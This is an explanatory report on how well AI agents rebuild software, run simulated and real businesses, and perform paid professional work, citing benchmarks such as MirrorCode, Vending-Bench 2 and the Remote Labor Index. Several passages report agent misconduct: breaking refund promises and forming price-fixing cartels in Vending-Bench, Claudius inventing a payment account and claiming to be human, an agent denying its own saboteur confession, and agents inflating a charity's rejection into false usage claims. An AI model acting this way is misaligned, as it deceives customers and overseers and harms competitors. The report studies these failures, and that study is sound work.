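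A rebuilt program can match the original even where the original is wrong. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a project in which agents rebuilt STAR, a tool that matches fragments of genetic material to their place in a genome. On two tests with yeast data, the new version gave the same result as the old one more than 99.8 per cent of the time. In this and seven similar projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the work was scientifically correct.

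A more recent case seems to be only a partial exception, because the agents had no single program to copy but were building an operating system, a familiar type of software with a great deal of public documentation. In November 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had designed a prototype operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. One engineer set the task, and over 1,000 subagents worked on it for eight days. The system starts on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. It is easy to check whether a laptop starts, but much harder to check whether anyone would prefer to use the system.

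### MirrorCode: rebuilding programs without seeing their code

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark built by Epoch AI and METR, two organisations that measure AI progress, tests how well agents can rebuild existing software. An agent gets a program that it can run but not read, along with documentation and sample tests. It has no internet access and has to write a new version that produces exactly the same output. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests on average so that an agent can't succeed by storing the answers in a table. A program counts as solved only if the new version passes every test.

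Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they technically failed the task, but few users would notice the difference. Gotree is about a thirtieth the size of Bun.

In June 2026 Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32 per cent, according to The Decoder. When a model failed a task, it usually still passed at least 90 per cent of the program's tests, but no model fully rebuilt the largest programs. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent.

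In the latest reported scores, from August, Claude Fable 5 solved 64 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 20 per cent, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 4, 2026* (2026). These figures probably come from Epoch AI's public leaderboard, which leaves out the small programs but usually gives agents ten times as many tokens as the original study did. Those differences would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than half as much as its predecessor. The rise from 56 to 64 per cent therefore doesn't measure two months' progress.

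Agents score much lower on ProgramBench, a similar benchmark that Meta released in May 2026. It has 200 programs and limits each attempt to six hours. Claude Opus 5 fully rebuilt nine of them (4.5 per cent), including the widely used database SQLite, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026). That was more than four times the previous best. The time limit may explain some of the difference from MirrorCode. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a rival version of the benchmark, also reports that an agent wrote the ProgramBench tests and that the documentation covers only part of what they check.

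The programs in MirrorCode are open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild others that did. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the successes, but Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped.

MirrorCode also covers only command-line programs that have a definite correct output. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task* quotes MirrorCode's creators as saying that their results "do not show that AI could perform any software implementation task". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, with no finished program to match, none met its standard for employees.

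### Maintenance and security

A program that passes its tests may still be hard to change. By the end of the compiler project, new features and fixes frequently broke existing features. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining defects but only partly succeeded. He considers the code reasonable but far below what an expert would write. Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarizes Lattner's main conclusion as being that automating the writing of code makes designing and maintaining it more important.

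People also find it hard to understand so much new code. The Bun port added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, reading them once would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on the tests and the reviewing agents. He argues that the team can still maintain Bun because each part of the Rust version closely resembles the Zig code they already know. Nobody had that advantage with the compiler, because the agents had designed most of it.

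Ordinary tests can miss serious faults. More than a million checks missed all 19 bugs that the Bun port introduced. One bug involved an instruction inside a safety check. Zig always carried out the instruction, but Rust left the equivalent check, including the instruction, out of the finished product, so the program worked in developers' tests and failed for users. Security faults can be even harder to find, because most tests check whether a program does what it should, not what else an attacker could make it do. Carlini, who used to break into companies' products for a living to find their weaknesses, worries about programmers releasing software that they have never checked themselves.

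The main reply to these criticisms is that agents can also find and fix defects. After the port, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool and fixed what it found. They also set up software that continuously feeds unusual input to parts of Bun. When something breaks, Claude proposes a fix and a person reviews it. Sumner says that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes in the old version to 609 in the new one.

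The reply is convincing for crashes and memory leaks, which software can detect. It is weaker for poor design, because nothing fails when an agent chooses a poor design, and the problems appear months later when somebody tries to add a feature. Bun's agents used a newer model than the compiler's agents did, and they started from a working design. We can't tell from the two cases which difference mattered more.

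Someone must also decide how a copied product should change. Next.js will continue to change, and Cloudflare can follow the Next.js developers' decisions only after they have made them. A large software team's output includes those decisions, along with support and other work besides writing code.

### Which of these programs people use

Bun's Rust port has the clearest production use. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Prisma, which makes database software, also used the port for the public beta of a hosting service. But according to Willison, Bun's developers had still not included it in a standard release on 19 July.

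The agents did not attract these users. Bun already had over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code users received the new version in an update.

At least one real site, a test version of the American government website CIO.gov, was using Cloudflare's copy of Next.js when it launched in February 2026. Cloudflare called the project experimental and said that it had not faced heavy traffic, so anyone adopting it did so at their own risk, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source*. In April, Cloudflare released a beta of EmDash, a replacement for the website software WordPress that its agents had built over two months, according to the company's *Introducing EmDash* (2026).

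No one has reported using the compiler or the browser in production. Carlini built the compiler to test the model and says the compiler cannot yet replace a real one. Even a perfect copy of GCC would probably attract few users, since GCC is free and programmers already have it.

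## Trials in which agents ran a business

A rebuilt program is finished once it passes its tests, but a business needs someone to reorder stock, pay suppliers and answer complaints for as long as it stays open. Researchers have tested agents on this kind of work in simulations and then with real customers and real money.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known simulation is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well agents run businesses. An agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, emails them orders, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay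 for more than ten days in a row. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

An agent produces 60 to 100 million tokens over the year, so it has to rely on notes and reminders. The original Vending-Bench had the same basic design. The second version adds late deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and suppliers that quote unreasonable prices, try to switch the goods or go bankrupt. Andon Labs based these changes on its experience with real vending machines.

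In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs found that the best models work at a steady rate all year and get low prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. An agent can therefore do badly without a dramatic mistake, by paying too much or gradually doing less.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than having a person play. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. But Astra beat the previous best by $4,333, more than five months of growth at that rate, so scores may reach $63,000 sooner.

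TheAgentCompany, a benchmark published in 2024 by researchers led from Carnegie Mellon University, simulated office work at a software company. Agents used the company's internal websites and sent messages to simulated colleagues. The best agent in the original study completed about a quarter of the 175 tasks. Each task was a separate piece of an employee's work, so the benchmark didn't test whether an agent could keep the company going.

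### High scores from broken promises

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that only the final bank balance counts, and some take this very literally. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". In the Arena, a version of the test where several agents run competing machines at the same location, it also agreed with a rival on the price of bottled water.

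Later models have behaved similarly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena run with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which the agents could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

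A real company that fixed prices with a competitor could be prosecuted, and customers who never got their refunds would complain to their banks. The simulated year ends before most of these consequences would arrive, so part of a high score may be money that a real business would later have to give back.

An agent that behaves well can also lose money because others exploit it. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) rated that model as better aligned than other recent Claude models but much worse at the vending business than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. According to a post collected by Backlist, Anthropic's documentation attributes the drop to Opus 4.8's weakness at resisting agents that tried to take advantage of it. Its honesty may therefore not have been what lost it money. A good shopkeeper has to be honest with customers and suspicious of suppliers, and the final balance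 does not measure these two traits separately.

### Project Vend: a shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same idea with real goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the shop for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesalers.

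Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. It also refused requests for harmful items. But it lost money, mostly through errors that a human shopkeeper would be unlikely to make:

- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.
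- It told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.
- After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, others wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss.
- It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they were almost all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days.

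At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal the next day, after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures. Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff.

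### What changed in the second phase

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December follow-up under the same title, describes what happened after Andon Labs and Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They also gave it software to keep track of customers, a browser for comparing prices, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could collect payment before ordering, but a person still had to approve its purchases.

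The business improved, and weeks in which it lost money became rare. It expanded to New York and London. Anthropic published charts of the profits but did not give a total in the text, and it joked that the shop still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

One of the most effective changes was a set of procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before it replied. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes became realistic. Because Claudius followed the procedure for every such request, it no longer had to remember the lesson of the tungsten cubes.

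Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive to set targets and stop Claudius giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these lost the shop the full price of an item. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash missed many of the same things as Claudius. A separate agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise was more useful because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

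Customers could still talk the agents into bad deals. One employee proposed setting a price now for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the customers, since Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try both versions of the set-up in their newsroom, where people had good reason to look for weaknesses. According to Futurism, the agents there started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A real shop would have fewer customers trying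 to trick it, but it could not rely on those customers losing interest.

### Andon Market: an AI manager with human staff

In 2026, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) explains that the founders were more interested in finding out where agents fail than in retail profits.

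Luna chose the stock, arranged rubbish collection and a security system, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by voice. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Andon Labs legally employed the shop's two workers and guaranteed their pay. Its staff could step in whenever Luna broke a rule.

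The shop opened in April. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and far too many candles. The shop had made only $2,000 in sales when Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI agent opens a new store* discussed the early press reports. If half of each sale was left after paying for the goods, it would have needed sales of $15,000 a month just to cover the rent. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The shop was still not profitable in mid-September.

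The shop's account fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, an article in the Russian magazine Profil. The drop of $38,814 may understate the loss. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which leaves only about $1,300 of the drop for everything else. Either sales covered nearly all of the wages, stock and other costs, or Andon Labs paid some bills from another account.

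Astra's strong result on Vending-Bench, a simulated profit of about $15,000 for the whole year, would pay Andon Market's rent for only two months.

The shop also had trouble with ordinary sales. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes two customers who wanted mugs. They had to order from Luna by telephone, but Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take payment. They spent about two weeks emailing Luna, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, before the mugs arrived broken.

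### How Luna dismissed an employee

The shop became widely known in August 2026, when Perrigo (2026) reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy after the shop opened but lost track of it and took no action for months.

The decision to dismiss the worker depended heavily on people. Profil reports that an Andon Labs employee prompted Luna to look for the forgotten staff handbook. Luna then identified the pattern and recommended a formal warning. The employee replied that the worker had already been through several formal conversations in person, and asked Luna to consider whether this was the right place for him. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, admitted that this was a leading question. Luna recommended dismissal only after being asked it, and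 Andon Labs staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

This case was therefore a poor example of autonomous management. Luna might never have looked at the record without the first prompt, and would have issued a warning without the second. Petersson thinks a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Luna was not ruthless, as people commonly worry an AI manager would be, but Petersson warned that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly.

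### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona found the coffee beans, set the menu, applied for food permits and hired the staff, while baristas made and served the coffee.

Mona handled much of this paperwork, but many Swedish companies ask for BankID, a digital identity document that an AI can't hold. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Mona therefore signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall, which did not ask for BankID, instead of looking for the cheapest supplier. A more capable model would also have lacked a BankID, though it might have asked a person who had one to sign a cheaper contract.

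Other mistakes did not have that excuse. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the odd purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* (Nova News) reports that one barista told AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit".

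Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks, but by May had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* puts that budget at over $21,000 and says much of the money went on setup. New cafés often spend heavily before they earn anything, so these figures don't show that Mona ran the café at a loss from day to day. The sales are also an unreliable measure of Mona's ability. Newspapers in several countries wrote about both businesses because an AI managed them, and some customers must have come to see that.

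### The Village's merchandise contest

In 2025, the AI Village held a contest without many of these complications. Four agents each had to open an online shop for printed merchandise, and the most profitable shop would win. The agents used printing services that make an item only after someone orders it, so they had no rent to pay and no stock or staff to manage.

AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that Claude Opus 4 won the contest with 40 orders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had eight orders and OpenAI's o3 had none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never listed a product. It spent the contest struggling to use its computer and published an article asking for help. An AI model wrote the page's summary, so some details may be wrong.

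Even opening a shop was difficult. Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a button that seemed not to work, until a viewer pointed out that its shop's name was too long. The agents also believed what strangers told them. After viewers said in the chat that demand for squirrel merchandise was soaring, agents designed squirrel shirts.

The agents had no money for advertising. Opus 4 promoted its shop with more than 25 articles on a site that lets anyone publish instantly, some of them about a mysterious 38.5 per cent discount. The agent running o3 tested the checkout and published an article saying the discount did not exist. Opus 4's first sale was of stickers reading "AI Village", which suggests some of its buyers were already watching the project.

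### Failures in groups of agents

The shops and the café each had one agent in charge. A large firm run by AI would need many agents, and they would have to share information and agree on the facts. Christine Kozobarich followed the AI Village as an outside observer, and her field report in Asterisk describes several ways this goes wrong.

One cause is that the agents rely on notes. A note such as "I checked the document thoroughly" omits how thorough the check was and what the agent was unsure about, and other agents then build on it. The Village's agents know about this weakness and write many handover notes and guides, but they rarely reread them. They can now search the Village's history, yet they still repeat old mistakes. Luna similarly wrote an attendance policy and then ran the shop without it.

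Agents also struggle to tell when open-ended work is done. When the Village's agents discussed uses for a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, one proposed a global artwork visible by satellite, and another reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and activities across 24 time zones. Each addition made some sense given the one before, but nobody could have carried out the whole plan. In an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and spent more time debating procedure than making policy. Agents can also stop too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once promised to make progress but stopped 80 minutes early, and the organisers eventually set up automatic reminders for idle agents.

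The agents also treated agreement as evidence. In a game where some were secret saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs, but the denials were so confident that the group began to doubt its own records. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

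Agreement among agents is useful only if they reach it independently. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. If the agents work independently and all give the same answer, it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the first, they will also all agree, but their answer is right only 80 per cent of the time.

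These faults can combine. During an earlier project on global poverty, the Village's agents built a website to help people check which benefits they could claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. The agents decided that the reply showed the tool was useful and saved a note to mention this in future emails. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other charities that Heifer's staff used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and that it had cut screening time by 90 per cent. Rereading the rejection would have exposed the mistake, but the agents relied on one another's summaries.

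A human owner may find it hard to correct an agent's false belief. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that they had invented. When people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. Their evidence was the logs of their own search, which did not show that the document existed.

Kozobarich says that the Village is a field site, not a controlled experiment, so its failures may not be typical. The compiler and the Bun port are counterexamples, in which dozens of agents worked together for days and mostly succeeded. Those projects had tests and scaffolds better suited to the work. When a test fails, every agent can see that the work isn't finished, and the agents can't make the test pass by agreeing with each other. Much of a firm's work, such as deciding whether a customer is satisfied or a supplier is trustworthy, has no such test.

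### Repeating a trial with better models and tools

One could argue that these faults will soon disappear because the models were old and the tools were poor. Vending-Bench 2 gives the cleanest comparison between models, since its rules stay the same while the model changes.

| Earlier model | Final balance | Later model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | +110% |
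| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | +28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | +61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | +36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | +2% |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | −2% |

Newer models usually do better, and OpenAI's score more than quadrupled over three steps. But Opus 4.8, which the table leaves out, did much worse than Opus 4.7. The small changes in the last two rows are well within the margins of error that Andon Labs reports. A business that switched to the latest version of its model could find that the new version negotiates worse than the old one.

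Project Vend shows that better tools can help a great deal, but it can't show which change mattered most, because the model, tools, instructions and customers' behaviour all changed. Some of the links between changes and results are still fairly clear. An agent that can always see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss by accident, and Claudius was unlikely to keep quoting unresearched prices once it had to research them first.

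Leniency has been harder to fix. Claudius gave in to customers in 2025, and so did the agent that Anthropic added to stop it. Luna had overlooked months of late arrivals when it dismissed the worker. It was then running on the newer Opus 4.8, according to an Andon Labs post that Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* reproduces. In July, when Luna was running on Fable 5, an employee warned that he would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". Anthropic suspects that this leniency comes from training models to be helpful. If so, a more capable model with the same training could still be too lenient. Stricter instructions can counteract it, but Opus 4.6's treatment of its customers shows that a model can also go too far the other way.

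Kozobarich expects better models to fix many basic errors but not all the problems that arise in groups. AI companies are adding reviews of an agent's memory between sessions and separate models that grade finished work. Both should help with cases like Heifer's, as long as the reviewer checks the original email and not just the notes.

Procedures are also limited because somebody has to notice a problem before they can write a rule against it. Andon Labs could easily tell Mona never to order eggs for a café without a stove, but the problem with the onion contract was harder to foresee. An agent could have found the law by searching if it had suspected there was something to look for. In that case, a member of staff happened to know the law.

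## Benchmarks of paid professional work

The shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm each show how an agent managed a single business. Benchmarks of paid work cover hundreds of assignments from many occupations, so they give a better idea of how often agents succeed. But each assignment ends when the agent delivers its work, so these benchmarks don't test whether an agent can keep a product or business running.

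The best-known benchmarks of paid professional work seem to contradict each other. In February 2026, the best score was 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index and 74 per cent on OpenAI's GDPval, although people graded both by comparing the AI's work with a professional's.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects, most of which real clients had paid for. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work.

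The professionals had charged $143,991 for the 240 projects and spent more than 6,000 hours on them. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200, because a few large projects raised the averages.

Each project consists of a client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. In one project, it receives a recorded voiceover for a tree-care company and has to produce a 60-second animated advertisement to go with it.

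Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. It passes if the majority consider it at least as good as the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. If the professional's version has small flaws, the graders allow similar ones in the agent's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

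The best agent in October 2025, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six projects, an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2 per cent of the total value, so the agent succeeded mostly on cheap projects. Across all the agents, graders found poor quality in 46 per cent of deliveries, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in 18 per cent. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes.

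### How the best score rose to 15.8 per cent

Scores rose slowly at first and then much faster, as the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows.

| Agent | Published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
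| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | About 38 |

Many reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent, the figure in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that score covered only 218 projects, because the American government restricted access to the model before the researchers could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6 per cent.

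The early gains could be luck, since Opus 4.6 passed only four more projects than Manus, but the later gains are too large for that. However, the scaffolds also improved. In the first study, agents typically had an hour for each project and spent an average of $2.34. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three models in July had up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent also inspected each delivery as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the second approved it or the budget ran out.

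Nobody has published scores for an old model in the new set-up, so we can't tell exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Two comparisons suggest that the models mattered a great deal. Opus 4.5 had much more time and better software than the first agents but passed only nine projects. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold.

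GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 seem to have no published scores on the index. All three came out after July, so the best current agent may do considerably better than 15.8 per cent.

### Web applications and games

The index includes web applications and games, but its developers do not publish separate automation rates for them. Mazeika and colleagues found that some agents made web games that worked but had graphics below a professional standard. Agents also had trouble checking and correcting their work when this required looking, listening and interacting, as it does in game and web development. They did better at interactive charts, which they could make by writing code alone.

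The same weakness left the breathing app with a sound switch that didn't work and the AI Village's puzzle game with a missing link. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety still listed playtesting a real-time game among the jobs that a professional can do quickly but current agents can't do.

The index also leaves out much of what a popular product needs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work on the back end, the part of a web service that runs on a server, because graders could not easily examine it in a browser. They excluded search engine optimisation too, because it takes time to see whether more people visit the site. An agent could therefore pass every web project in the index without showing that it can attract users.

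### GDPval and near-parity with experts

OpenAI designed GDPval to cover a wide range of office work. The company picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, all from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the experts had an average of 14 years' experience.

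In one task, the AI acts as an account manager at a medical equipment company and prepares a quote for a possible client. It gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the relevant international standards online. In another, it combines two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

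In OpenAI's benchmark, expert graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the AI's is better, as good, or worse. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. OpenAI wrote and ran the test, so it is reassuring that a competitor's model did best.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had a score of 74 per cent by February 2026, counting wins and ties. Graders preferred the model's work to the experts' in 60 per cent of comparisons, rated the two equal in 14 per cent, and preferred the experts' work in 26 per cent. The model therefore won more than twice as often as it lost, which is better than parity with the experts, but only on these tasks.

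### Versions graded by a model

Human experts are expensive, so the company Artificial Analysis runs a variant of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, that uses an AI model as the grader. In the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed, Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' answers to GDPval's public tasks and picked the better one. Artificial Analysis turns these results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A larger gap in ratings means the higher-rated model wins more often.

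GDPval-AA does not include any human work, so its ratings can't show whether a model is as good as a professional. For example, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1,861 points on the second version, over 100 more than Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means the grader would pick Opus 5's answer about 64 per cent of the time, but a client might still reject both answers.

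Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have scored lower because it stopped working on its answers sooner. It used 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Opus 5.

The Center for AI Safety tested how far an AI grader can be trusted on the Remote Labor Index. It built a grader that opened and inspected both deliveries, and adjusted it until its average pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human graders'. When tried on newer models, the AI grader passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for human graders. It passed 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's projects, compared with 8.3 per cent for human graders.

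One reason is that a grader has to use the same professional software as the agent doing the work, and current AI models use it badly. When a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader would have to open the 3D model to notice this. The AI grader still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, which supports using GDPval-AA to compare them.

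OpenAI also has an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer assignments. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This result is not comparable with the 74 per cent on the original GDPval or with Artificial Analysis's ratings.

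### Why one benchmark gave 4 per cent and another 74

Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index and GDPval with APEX-Agents, a benchmark that covers the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
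| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Where the tasks came from | Mostly real freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Usual output | Video, audio, images and 3D models | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | A text answer |
| Information supplied | Only what the agent needs | Only what the agent needs | Relevant files mixed with irrelevant ones |
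| Grading | People compare the work with a professional's | People compare the work with a professional's | An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

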